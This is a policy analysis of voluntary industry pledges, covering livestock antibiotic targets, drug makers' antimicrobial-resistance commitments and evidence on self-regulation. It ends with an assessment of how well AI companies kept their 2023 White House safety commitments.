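British sales halved in the four years to 2018 but fell only another 11 percent over the next seven, with a 2 percent rise in 2025. Use in pigs and meat poultry fell that year, but some sectors used more after disease outbreaks, according to FarmingUK's *Animal antibiotic sales remain 56% below 2014 levels despite slight rise* (2026). The share of *E. coli* resistant to three or more classes of antibiotic rose to 29 percent, the first clear rise in the series, though one year is too little to call a trend. Dutch sales rose 4.5 percent in 2023, and Wageningen University & Research's *MARAN 2024 decline in antibiotic resistance in animals is levelling off* reports that the fall in resistance has slowed. In December 2026 the European Medicines Agency's *New report provides first EU-level analysis of antimicrobial use by animal species* (2026) noted a recent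 increase in sales across the EU.

Industry leaders say farmers' antibiotic use is getting close to the amount sick animals need. RUMA's Cat McLaughlin said in 2025 that some sectors may already have reached sustainable levels (FarmingUK, *UK praised as leader on AMR as next wave of antibiotic targets*). The animal welfare minister, Baroness Hayman, agreed that "the easy wins are behind us" (Vet Times, 2025). The argument is reasonable because a target that keeps falling would eventually make farmers leave sick animals untreated.

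An industry that wanted less demanding targets would also say the same thing, and the pressure has eased. The Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), a report by British MPs, credits the government with progress on antibiotic use in animals but finds the targets in its 2024–2029 plan less ambitious than the previous ones.

National averages can't show whether farmers have cut antibiotic use as far as they can, because a stable average can include farms that use several times more than their neighbours. The Dutch figures for individual farms are more useful. A poultry farm that treats its birds for 25 to 35 days a year would have to cut its use by 60 to 71 percent just to reach the benchmark.

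## Promises that needed someone else to pay: drug companies and antimicrobial resistance since 2016

Even if farmers use fewer antibiotics, doctors will need new drugs for infections that the old ones no longer cure. In January 2016, 85 companies and nine trade associations promised at the World Economic Forum in Davos to help supply these drugs, and asked governments to make that profitable. Jim O'Neill's review, which also led to Britain's livestock targets, helped the signatories develop the pledge.

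### What the companies offered and what they wanted

The signatories of the Davos Declaration committed to encouraging more careful use of antibiotics, investing more in research and supporting affordable access in all countries, according to GSK's *Global pharmaceutical industry calls on governments to work with them*. They wanted governments to pay for antibiotics in ways that made profits depend less on how much companies sold. McKenna (2016), in *Pharma Industry Calls on Governments to Fund New Antibiotics*, quotes their request for "the funds needed to create a sustainable and predictable market".

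That September, 13 large companies followed up with a roadmap of four commitments they pledged to deliver by 2020, according to IFPMA's *Leading Pharmaceutical Companies Present Industry Roadmap to Combat Antimicrobial Resistance* (2016). The roadmap itself, GSK's *Industry Roadmap for Progress on Combating Antimicrobial Resistance* (2016), was less definite and stated that "the precise endpoints are not yet defined in all cases".

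| Promise | Main content | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Collaborate on science and clinical trials; press for lump-sum payments and other incentives | None |
| Factories | Agree on a common framework for antibiotic waste, then on safe discharge limits | 2018 for the framework, 2020 for the limits |
| Access | Help remove supply bottlenecks; find business models that widen access and pay companies enough | None |
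| Promotion | Review marketing and end whatever encourages misuse | End of 2017 |

Only the promises on factories and promotion had deadlines, probably because companies could keep those without government money. The research promise did not specify a number of drugs or an amount of spending. Signatories of the Davos Declaration could also withdraw their names at any time.

### Why an antibiotic in reserve earns so little

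Most medicines earn more as doctors prescribe them more. But doctors try to use a new antibiotic as little as possible, because every use gives bacteria a chance to become resistant to it.

Suppose a company spends $500 million developing an antibiotic for infections that resist older drugs (the numbers are invented). Hospitals give it to 5,000 patients a year at $4,000 each, which brings in $20 million. Making the drug, monitoring its safety and running follow-up trials cost $30 million a year, so the company loses $10 million a year even after the drug is on sale.

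To cover those costs and recover the $500 million over ten years, the company needs $80 million a year. It could charge $16,000 per patient, but hospitals would resist paying that while cheaper drugs still cure most infections. Or it could persuade doctors to treat at least 20,000 patients, which would speed up resistance. Under a subscription, governments would pay the $80 million no matter how little of the drug their hospitals used.

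The American company Achaogen, whose chief executive endorsed the Davos Declaration, won US approval for its antibiotic plazomicin in June 2018. It sold less than $1 million of the drug that year and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. Other investors could see that a company might go bankrupt even after getting an antibiotic approved.

### Who stayed in research

Some signatories withdrew from antibiotic work around the time they signed or soon after. AstraZeneca agreed to sell its small-molecule antibiotics business to Pfizer in August 2016, a month before the roadmap it signed was published. Novartis, another signatory, ended its antibacterial research in 2018.

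The best record of what the others did comes from the Access to Medicine Foundation, a Dutch non-profit that scores drug companies every few years. Its *2026 Antimicrobial Resistance Benchmark* (2026) counts 60 projects at large research companies, down from 92 in 2021. The count includes vaccines and new versions of existing drugs.

Merck & Co. cut its projects by 85 percent, to two. Johnson & Johnson, which ended its infectious disease and vaccine research in 2023, cut its projects by 64 percent, to five. Sanofi went from six projects to three and Pfizer from 13 to eight. These four companies account for about 28 of the 32 projects lost, so the change from eight large companies in the 2021 edition to seven in the new one can't explain much of the decline.

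Of the seven large companies, only GSK, Shionogi and Otsuka are still developing innovative drugs. GSK has half of the 60 projects. In 2016 its chief executive said a potential first-in-class antibiotic was about to enter late-stage trials. This was probably gepotidacin, which won approval in 2025 for urinary infections and gonorrhoea. Small companies now do much of the remaining work. Six of the eight the Foundation assessed are developing innovative drugs, but they have far less money to bring them to market.

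The industry's own spending figures show no such decline. In 2017 companies formed the AMR Industry Alliance to coordinate their work on resistance and report on it. In a survey that the research institute RAND Europe ran for the alliance between 2021 and 2023, its 34 members with research programmes reported investing about $2 billion a year (AMR Industry Alliance, 2024). An earlier survey had found at least $1.8 billion a year.

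Companies can spend more on fewer projects, since late-stage trials cost far more than laboratory work. The membership is also much broader than the seven companies in the benchmark, and includes makers of diagnostic tests. But members reported these sums themselves, and inflation could account for most of the rise of about a tenth.

### A billion dollars for small companies

In July 2020, more than 20 large drug companies announced the AMR Action Fund, which would invest about $1 billion in small developers and bring two to four new antibiotics to market by 2030. At the launch, the companies acknowledged that the effort would be futile without changes in how health systems pay for antibiotics, according to Citeline's *Big Pharma’s $1Bn Antibiotic Development Fund Offers ‘Breathing Room’ For Reimbursement Fix*.

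AMR Action Fund's *How We Invest* lists 14 current and former investments but omits how much of the billion the Fund has spent. It shows an approved drug for only one of the 14, Utility Therapeutics, which won US approval in April 2024 for pivmecillinam, a treatment for urinary infections. Doctors in Europe had already used the drug for decades, so it was hardly a new antibiotic, though it was new to American patients. If it counts, the Fund is halfway to the lower end of its goal with about three years left. A drug from Venatorx, another of its companies, was under regulatory review in early 2026 and could become the second.

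The Fund has helped keep open some companies that might otherwise have closed. But it invests by buying their shares, so it needs someone to later buy those shares or the drugs, and a poor market for antibiotics makes that less likely.

### Setting a safe limit for factory waste

Antibiotic factories can release drug residues into rivers, where bacteria that survive the drugs multiply. The industry's limits for these residues are "predicted no-effect concentrations", levels unlikely to favour resistant bacteria or harm other life in the water, according to CIDRAP.

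To set a limit on antibiotic concentrations that guards against resistance, scientists usually take the lowest concentration that stops the most sensitive bacteria from growing and divide it by a safety factor, often 10. If growth stops at 1 microgram per litre, a factor of 10 gives a limit of 0.1. They set a separate limit to protect algae and other organisms, and a cautious manufacturer follows the lower of the two.

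Whether a factory meets the limit can depend on where the company measures. If its wastewater contains 10 micrograms of an antibiotic per litre and the river dilutes it 200 times, the concentration in the river is 0.05 micrograms per litre, half the limit, but the water leaving the pipe is at 100 times the limit. The industry's standard allows companies to count dilution. The stringent option in WHO's 2024 guidance applies the limit at the end of the pipe, and no company in the 2026 benchmark has reported meeting it there.

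### How many factories comply

The companies largely kept their promises on standards. The Alliance published its first discharge limits in 2018, two years early, and later turned its framework into a standard that outsiders can check. Since 2023 the British standards body BSI has certified antibiotics made to that standard. It had issued 100 certificates in more than 20 countries by the end of 2025, according to the AMR Industry Alliance's *2025 Year In Review*. This is real verification, but it covers only the products that companies submit. Members are required only to work towards the standard, not to meet it.

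Compliance is harder to establish. In RAND Europe's survey, members' own factories met the criteria over 90 percent of the time and their suppliers over 50 percent of the time. The AMR Industry Alliance announced this as "90% of surveyed members met the Alliance's Manufacturing Standards", which is a stronger claim and leaves out the suppliers. The Alliance has since published yearly reviews of its work, but its online library, *Reports & Guidance*, lists no newer survey of compliance.

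The Access to Medicine Foundation asked 17 companies what share of their products met the limits in the rivers that receive the waste.

| What companies reported in 2026 | Companies (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Any compliance figures for their own plants | 10 |
| Full compliance at their own plants | 7 |
| Any compliance figures for suppliers | 8 |
| Full compliance at both | 3 (Aurobindo, GSK, Sandoz) |

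The number of companies reporting on suppliers has risen from four in 2021 to eight. But two of the eight, Hikma and Sandoz, were not in the earlier benchmark, so some of the increase comes from a change in the sample. The Foundation reports that, on average across the industry, 40 percent of supplier-made products are within the limits.

These are all the companies' own figures, and they count products or criteria rather than factories, so they can't show how many sites comply. Outsiders have had little data to check them against. By late 2023, none of the 16 companies that the Access to Medicine Foundation had urged to be more open had published audit results or discharge levels, according to the Foundation's *The 2021 AMR Benchmark pinpointed opportunities for companies. Did they take them?* Shionogi now publishes results for each product and the countries where its plants are.

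Few laws back the standard. UN-Water describes antibiotic pollution from factories as largely unregulated, and WHO meant its guidance partly as a basis for binding rules. China and India, which make many of the world's antibiotics, are tightening their rules.

### Access in poorer countries

A company usually has to register a drug with a country's regulator before selling it there, so registrations are a rough test of the access promise. The large companies in the 2026 benchmark had registered their products in an average of 24 of 113 low- and middle-income countries. For patented medicines, the average rose from 11 countries in 2021 to 16. Makers of generic drugs had registered their off-patent products in an average of nine countries, with no significant progress since 2021.

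New drugs can spread slowly. Cipla, an Indian company that signed the roadmap, now has the global rights to Achaogen's antibiotic plazomicin but has not registered it in any more of these countries since 2021.

Children have even less access. The Foundation looked at 19 child-friendly versions of essential drugs in 46 sub-Saharan African countries. In 17 of them, none of the companies had registered any of the 19. Some of the 17 countries lack a working regulator, which is a fair reason for not registering, but companies had already registered adult versions of their drugs in ten of the 17.

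The companies do much better at having access strategies. The large companies have one for 46 of their 47 marketed products, but it can be a general policy that covers everything the company sells. The companies supplied the registration figures themselves, and the averages leave out those that submitted no data. Merck gave the Foundation nothing beyond what it had already published.

### Promotion

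The promise on promotion should have been the easiest to keep, because a company can change its marketing on its own. Sales representatives whose bonuses depend on the number of antibiotics sold have a reason to encourage doctors to overprescribe. A company can remove that reason by paying a fixed salary or by rewarding something other than sales volume.

The Foundation found no significant progress since 2021 in the large companies' efforts to discourage overselling, although the roadmap had set a deadline of 2017. All of them except Merck did well on a newer test of their rules for dealing with doctors. Nearly half of the ten generic companies had no specific safeguards of that kind in their public policies.

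The Alliance says that about 80 percent of its members have strategies for responsible use. A strategy can be anything from a leaflet for doctors to a new bonus scheme, so it is hard to infer from this figure what sales staff do. The Foundation's scores have a similar weakness, since they depend largely on policies that companies publish or share with it.

### What governments paid

Britain went furthest in giving companies what they had asked for. In a pilot that began in 2022, the National Health Service in England agreed to pay up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, Pfizer's ceftazidime-avibactam and Shionogi's cefiderocol, regardless of how much its hospitals used. It made this model permanent in May 2024. A £10 million contract, worth about $13 million, would cover a sixth of the $80 million a year that the hypothetical company needed. That is generous for a country of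 Britain's size, but a company would need similar contracts from several other countries.

According to Politico's *Number of drug candidates to fight superbugs shrinks significantly* (2026), the European Union will instead reward a company that develops an important new antibiotic with a voucher, which the company can use for an extra year of market protection on another of its medicines or sell to another company. For a medicine that earns $500 million more a year without generic competition, the voucher would be worth up to $500 million. Patients and health systems would pay for this through higher prices for the other medicine, rather than governments paying from a budget.

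The United States matters most because it is the largest drug market. The PASTEUR bill would have the federal government buy access to important new antibiotics through subscription contracts. Its sponsors introduced it in 2020, 2021 and 2023, but Congress did not pass it. A March 2026 meeting called for more incentives, and the Access to Medicine Foundation's (2026) report on it mentioned British, Swedish and European efforts but no American one.

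### Broken promises or an unmet condition?

Critics can say that the companies accepted praise for joining the fight against resistance and then quit. The companies can answer that they asked for a working market from the start and mostly didn't get one.

On research, the companies have the better case that they were honest. They had explained publicly why antibiotics lose money, and Achaogen's bankruptcy confirmed it. The roadmap also never committed anyone to a particular number of projects. Johnson & Johnson could therefore close its programme without breaking a specific promise, but only because the companies had promised very little.

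Still, the unmet condition doesn't fully explain why some companies left this poor market, because GSK, Shionogi and Otsuka stayed. Of the two companies with British contracts, Shionogi now has the most innovative pipeline of the seven large companies, while Pfizer has no new medicine in development that meets any of WHO's criteria for innovation. The British money was evidently not enough to keep Pfizer developing innovative antibiotics, and Shionogi, which has long specialised in infections, might have carried on without it.

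The excuse is much weaker for the other promises. Companies could change their sales bonuses without subscription payments, and they made more progress on factory waste even though that also cost them money. The excuse partly holds for access, because small markets and low prices discourage registration, but many of the drugs are old ones that companies already make and sell elsewhere.

The condition was also too vague to test. The companies' request for a "predictable market" and the roadmap's call for an "adequate" reward included no sum, list of countries or date, so a company could always say that governments had not yet done enough. (Climate pledges that depend on "policy support" have the same flaw.) The companies could have promised to keep a set number of projects going if the richest countries together guaranteed, say, $300 million a year for each important new antibiotic by 2020.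 It would then have been clear whether the companies were bound by their promise or free to leave.

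## What separates kept pledges from abandoned ones

The drug companies' research promise was too vague for anyone to enforce, but a precise target doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its pledge. BP dropped one that had both a number and a deadline. The table compares thirteen pledges on six features that might explain why companies kept some and not others. "Consequence" means a penalty for a firm that fails, and "law" means a legal backstop that firms had reason to take seriously.

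| Pledge | Precise target | Outside measurement | Consequence | Cost to firm | Rivals covered | Law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cigarette code, 1964 | No | Partly | Partly | Low | Yes | Until 1965 | Diluted |
| British tobacco agreements | Partly | Partly | No | Low | Yes | Partly | Partly kept, then replaced by law |
| Companies' 2020 climate targets | Yes | No | No | Varied | No | Partly | 61% reached, 31% disappeared |
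| BP's cut in output | Yes | Partly | No | High | No | No | Diluted, then abandoned |
| Bankers' climate alliance | Partly | No | No | High | Partly | No | Closed |
| Oil and gas methane charter | Partly | Partly | No | Low | Partly | Partly | Due in 2030; world emissions flat |
| US chicken companies' pledges | Yes | Partly | Partly | Medium | Partly | No | Kept, then diluted by some |
| US antibiotic growth labels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low | Yes | Yes | Kept |
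| Danish halt to growth promoters | Yes | Yes | Partly | Low | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Dutch livestock targets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Medium | Yes | Yes | Two met, one about four years late |
| British livestock targets | Yes | Yes | Partly | Medium | Partly | Partly | National target met early |
| Drug makers' research promise | No | Partly | No | High | Partly | No | Fewer projects |
| Drug makers' factory waste promise | Yes | Partly | No | Medium | Partly | No | Limits set early, compliance incomplete |

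Several of these scores are debatable. Although the cigarette code had $100,000 fines, it gets only "partly" for consequences because a company could resign and owe nothing. The American growth labels get "yes" for law, even though the FDA had put off its hearings since 1977, because a court had ordered those hearings by the time the companies signed up. BP reports its own output, but investors watch the figure so closely that it would be hard to fake. Cutting methane counts as cheap because companies can often sell the gas they save, though it can be expensive for the owner of a few old wells.

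Outside measurement looks important. The four pledges that score "yes" on it all did well, but three of them also had a law behind them and covered nearly every competitor, so the table can't show which feature made the difference. The British livestock targets had good national sales data but weaker legal backing and narrower coverage, which is some evidence that measurement matters, though the national target was also fairly easy.

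The evidence on cost is better, because some companies made cheap and expensive promises at the same time. BP beat its target for emissions from its own operations but dropped its target for oil and gas output. Drug makers published limits on factory waste two years early, while several of them cut back their antibiotic research. In both cases, companies did better on the cheaper promise, even though the managers and the public pressure were much the same. Low cost isn't enough, however, since progress on methane has been slow even though cutting it is cheap.

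### Responsible Care and the plants outside it

The best-known test of whether a pledge changed what companies did is a study of the American version of Responsible Care, published in 2000.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted the Responsible Care programme in October 1989, when the industry's reputation was still suffering from the Bhopal accident in India, which killed thousands of people. Members had to follow more than 100 management practices, but they chose their own targets and graded their own progress. One code required them to keep reducing waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper.

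In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, about a third of them owned by members. They took data on toxic releases from the plants' reports to the government and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was. They also estimated what a plant of a given size and product would normally emit, so that large plants wouldn't look dirty just because of their size.

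Members started out dirtier than other firms of their kind and did not catch up. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. Members also improved more slowly relative to the norm for their size and product, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year, but that gap was no longer statistically significant in a model that allowed for fixed differences between firms. The study therefore gives no evidence that membership helped, but it doesn't prove that membership made companies worse.

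Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. Or the programme may have turned public attention towards companies that stayed out, in which case the comparison understates its effect. Comparing members with non-members was still necessary, because the whole industry's toxic emissions, weighted by danger, fell by nearly half over the period, and anyone who looked only at members would probably have called the programme a success.

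### What larger comparisons find

In a 2003 review that drew on new case studies, the OECD judged the economic efficiency of voluntary approaches "generally low" and doubted their environmental effect. To measure this effect, the economists Morgenstern and Pizer commissioned studies of seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan, each with an estimate of what would have happened without the programme. The estimated effects ranged from zero to 28 percent, according to Morgenstern and Pizer's article in Resources (2007).

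The highest figure came from the American 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals, whose effect researchers still dispute. All the energy and climate programmes achieved less than 10 percent, typically about 5 percent. *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a later summary by Morgenstern and Pizer, puts the overall effect at probably no more than 5 percent below a credible baseline.

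Stronger incentives made little difference to how much each participant cut. Denmark refunded nearly all the carbon tax of energy-intensive firms that signed an energy efficiency agreement, and required full repayment if they didn't comply. Studies put the effect at 2 to 8 percent, and the higher figure comes from a small number of firms. But incentives did persuade more firms to join. If participants cut their emissions by 5 percent, an industry's total falls by 1 percent when they account for a fifth of its emissions, and by 4.5 percent when they account for nine tenths.

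Dijkgraaf, de Jong and colleagues (2010) compared 24 OECD countries, instead of firms, between 1978 and 2006. After accounting for taxes, subsidies and standards, they found very little statistical evidence that negotiated energy agreements work. The agreements may do nothing, but a 5 percent effect on part of a country's industry would also be hard to see in national figures.

Weak goals seem to be part of the reason voluntary programmes have had poor results. Darnall and Sides drew this link after pooling nine studies from 1999 to 2007, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). Darnall said that specific, challenging goals lead to better performance, and that companies outside a programme may set themselves stronger goals than the programme does.

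### England's Responsibility Deal

In 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, in which food, alcohol and other organisations in England pledged to improve people's health. The health secretary said the deal would achieve more than legislation, faster and at lower cost. Eventually 776 organisations joined.

Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018), in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, brought together the results of an independent evaluation. The evaluation had no comparison group and no measurements from before the Deal, so the researchers reviewed the actions that organisations reported and judged which ones the Deal had probably caused.

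| Area | Actions the Deal probably caused |
|---|---|
| Food | 26% |
| Physical activity | 15% |
| Alcohol | 11% |
| Health at work | 7% |

These percentages are judgements based on patchy reports, and they count actions rather than improvements in health. But participants also described companies pledging things they were already doing, and one business representative expected this to be true of 99 percent of the pledges.

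Industry held 16 of the 21 seats on the group that oversaw the Deal. Companies mostly chose to give customers information, which rarely changes what people eat or drink, and avoided measures such as higher prices or limits on marketing. Six health organisations had withdrawn from the alcohol discussions before the launch because they thought industry's interests were coming first. The Deal may have been a success for the companies, since some of them probably delayed regulation.

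*How commerce influences health and oral health* (Chestnutt and Cope, November 2026), a review, contrasts the Deal with Britain's tax on sugary drinks. The tax, announced in 2016, applied to drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, so manufacturers could avoid it by using less sugar. The average sugar content of drinks in its scope fell by 46 percent between 2015 and 2020.

The contrast is not quite fair, because sweeteners can easily replace the sugar in a soft drink, but no similar ingredient can replace the alcohol in whisky. The review's assessment of the Deal also relies on Knai and colleagues, so it is not independent evidence.

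Weak checking is common in this field. In *The use of private regulatory measures to create healthy food retail environments*, Dancey, Reeve and colleagues (2024) found 35 articles on 26 schemes by shops, hospitals and other organisations to sell healthier food. Fifteen of the articles described monitoring and two described enforcement. Some schemes may have had checks that nobody wrote about, but two articles are too few to show much about what enforcement achieves.

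### Is the threat of a law what matters?

A popular explanation, which fits several cases, is that companies keep their pledges when they fear a law. For example, Danish farmers gave up growth promoters after the government banned two of them, and Dutch farmers and vets cut antibiotic use while the government was considering whether to stop vets from selling drugs.

The American nuclear industry also fits. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who credits its self-policing body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave the government regulator its assessments of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. But the industry had few companies and little competition, so its members also had less to gain by cheating.

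American chicken companies, however, gave up antibiotics mainly because their customers wanted them to, and British food companies reduced salt without any penalty for refusing. In 2003 the Food Standards Agency set out to cut average salt intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6 by 2010. It later set targets for 85 types of food, and it checked progress by testing people's urine. By 2011 intake had fallen to about 8.1 grams, 40 percent of the planned cut. Some of this came from people adding less salt at the table, but manufacturers also cut the salt content of breakfast cereals by 57 percent between 2004 and 2011.

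How a government makes the threat may also matter. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants that promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and significantly less likely if they had a poor record. They were also more likely to follow through if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions, probably because plants that volunteer already mean to improve, while those that sign under threat want to remove the threat.

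A pledge often removes the threat of regulation that led companies to sign it, as the American cigarette code and the British agreement of 1971 did. The threat only makes companies comply if it remains after they sign and somebody measures the result.

The effect of a threat is also hard to separate from the reasons for making it. Governments threaten industries that the public is already angry with, often when cheap alternatives exist, and both the anger and the alternatives would encourage change even without a threat. In a hypothetical group of 100 industries, half are under strong public pressure. Pledges succeed in 80 percent of the industries under pressure and 20 percent of the others, and threats make no difference. If the government threatens 40 of the industries under pressure and 10 of the others, pledges will succeed in 34 of the 50 threatened industries and 16 of the other 50,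 so the threats will appear to more than double the success rate.

Selection can bias comparisons in either direction. Jennifer Nash, who studied the codes of American trade associations, found that they arise only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider unsafe. If those industries are also the hardest to change, a simple comparison would make both threats and pledges look less effective than they are. Resources for the Future's *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs* points out that, within an industry, firms with more opportunities for cuts are more likely to join, which makes pledges look more effective.

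A pledge programme can survive without sanctions. Bekker, Mays and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative institutional analysis for public health*, compared the Responsibility Deal with a similar Dutch programme, All About Health. Neither had sanctions, but the British government quietly wound down the Deal from 2015, while the Dutch government extended its programme for five years in 2016. Bekker and colleagues attribute the difference to the Dutch tradition of consensus, in which organisations gradually came to accept their pledges as part of their work. They didn't compare the effects on health, so the Dutch programme may have lasted longer without achieving more.

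### Stricter rules when a pledge fails

Governments can maintain the threat of regulation by deciding in advance what will happen if a pledge fails. Under this approach, which regulatory scholars call "responsive regulation", the government starts with a voluntary programme and moves to stricter rules only if companies don't do what they pledged.

Magnusson and Reeve (2015), in *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"*, worked out such a plan for salt in Australia, where a voluntary programme had made uneven progress. Compliance with its target for processed meat, for instance, ranged from 14 to 90 percent. Before starting, the government would set a national target and measure how much salt people eat and how much is in their food. The plan then has four phases:

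1. Companies accept voluntary targets and report what they do. The government names those that fall short and publishes a timetable for legislation.
2. The targets apply to each manufacturer's own products. Products that miss them must carry a warning label, and an independent agency can fine companies that don't submit plans and reports.
3. Companies that still lag must sign enforceable agreements with penalties. Companies that comply stay in phase 2.
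4. The government sets compulsory salt limits.

One company among fifty has little influence on whether the industry reaches its target, so it may as well let the others do the work, even when the whole industry is threatened with stricter rules. The third phase addresses this by applying stricter rules only to the companies that fall behind, which gives each one its own reason to comply.

The plan still depends on whether companies believe the government will legislate if they miss the target. Suppose an industry saves £9 million by ignoring a target for three years, and a law would then cost it £20 million. If companies think there is a 30 percent chance of a law, they expect to lose £6 million and will ignore the target. At 60 percent, they expect to lose £12 million and will comply. Publishing the timetable and the test for failure in advance should make companies think a law is more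 likely, because a minister would then have to explain any failure to act.

However, new governments can easily abandon such plans. In 2010, Britain's new coalition moved the salt programme from the independent Food Standards Agency to the health department, and later made it part of the Responsibility Deal. Magnusson and Reeve were also proposing a design, not reporting results. Denmark's yellow card for pig farms is probably the closest working example, but its limits were compulsory from the start.

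### The best case for voluntary pledges

Supporters of voluntary pledges can accept most of this evidence and still favour them, because the realistic alternative is often no law. Morgenstern and Pizer think voluntary programmes make sense when a law seems premature, lacks political support or will take a long time. They also point out that a 5 percent cut is not trivial, since some countries' obligations under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, were roughly that size.

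Pledges can also work faster than regulation. American drug makers changed their labels in about three years, while the FDA had taken five to withdraw a single poultry drug. Pledges also let companies and officials learn which measures work and what they cost before lawmakers require them.

Responsible Care changed after outsiders measured it. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. King and Lenox studied an earlier period, so their results can't show whether the newer version works better.

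A shared method of measurement may be the most lasting benefit of voluntary pledges. Before a government can limit methane leaks or antibiotic waste, people have to agree on how to measure them, and companies have the sites and much of the data. Lawmakers can later make the same method compulsory. Companies that already use it have less reason to object, and some may even want the law. During the Responsibility Deal, some food companies said they would prefer regulation because it would stop competitors from benefiting without doing anything.

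The main risk of a pledge is that it delays a law. Suppose a pledge would cut pollution by 5 percent immediately, and a law that would cut it by 30 percent is three years away. Over those three years, the pledge prevents 15 percent of one year's pollution. But each year it delays the law adds 25 percent, the difference between the two cuts. The pledge therefore does more harm than good if it delays the law by more than about seven months, and only good if no law is coming.

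Morgenstern and Pizer found that the most cooperative firms tend to join first and start with the most profitable changes, so a programme's early progress can slow just when deeper cuts are needed. They see no solid evidence that voluntary action can produce sharp and fundamental improvements.

### How far thirteen cases can go

Six features with three possible scores each can combine in 729 ways, and thirteen pledges can cover at most thirteen of them. The pledges are also not a random sample. They are well documented, mostly American or European, and often famous because they went unusually well or badly. Some are closely related. For example, EU rules influenced all three European livestock programmes. Anyone who scores the pledges also already knows how they ended, and may be inclined to see a weak threat wherever a pledge failed.

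BP's output pledge shows that a precise target doesn't guarantee success, and the chicken pledges show that companies sometimes make costly changes without a law requiring them. But these few cases can't show how much a precise target or an outside audit improves the odds that a pledge is kept.

The larger studies are better for that purpose, though they mostly cover pollution and energy programmes from the 1980s to the early 2000s. King and Lenox warn that their study, despite covering thousands of plants, is a single case. They could do the study only because American law required those plants to report their toxic emissions. A government that wanted firmer answers could audit a random half of the companies in a new programme and compare them with the rest, provided it could measure both groups' results in the same way.

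## Voluntary AI safety commitments judged by the same tests

AI companies have made safety promises since 2023 while competing to release more capable models. New models appear every few months, so a pledge can be out of date before anyone has checked it. A single AI incident could also cause great harm, whereas cigarettes, greenhouse gases and resistant bacteria cause harm over years.

### What the companies promised

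In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- have people attack their models to find dangerous abilities, known as red-teaming
- share information about risks
- protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run
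- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark images and sound made by AI
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- study the risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change

The July text covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4. Read literally, it did not apply to a company whose new model was slightly weaker than a rival's. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

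In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. In it, the company would define how much risk was too much and commit not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had such frameworks, and others wrote theirs to meet the deadline.

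OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the newest pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026, after a series of alarming safety failures. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

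### How companies scored on the White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest assessment of any of these promises. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76 percent, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

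The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged less than 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, part of the gap reflects which companies signed first, a problem that also affects studies of pollution programmes.

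Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and only OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two of the three indicators. Some of the eleven hardly develop models of their own and had little to protect, so their scores reflect a fault in the pledge as much as in the companies. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34 percent.

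All 16 companies published what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had shared non-public information with the government. No company satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that kept a promise in private scored the same as one that ignored it. A company that did 24 of the 30 things it promised but published evidence for only 15 would score 50 percent instead of 80. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish proof.

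This matters most for model weights, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief. The 17 percent figure therefore doesn't show that most companies left their weights unprotected. But for each of the three indicators, at least one company safely published something, so the need for secrecy only partly excuses the lack of disclosure.

Other scoring choices made companies look better. Eight of the 16 don't make models that produce images or sound, yet they received full points for marking such content. Without those 32 points, the average falls from 52 to about 49 percent. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The scoring also relied entirely on evidence from the companies themselves.

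The score is therefore best read as a measure of how much companies showed the public by the end of 2024. It doesn't measure whether the pledge changed their behavior. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to help answer that question.

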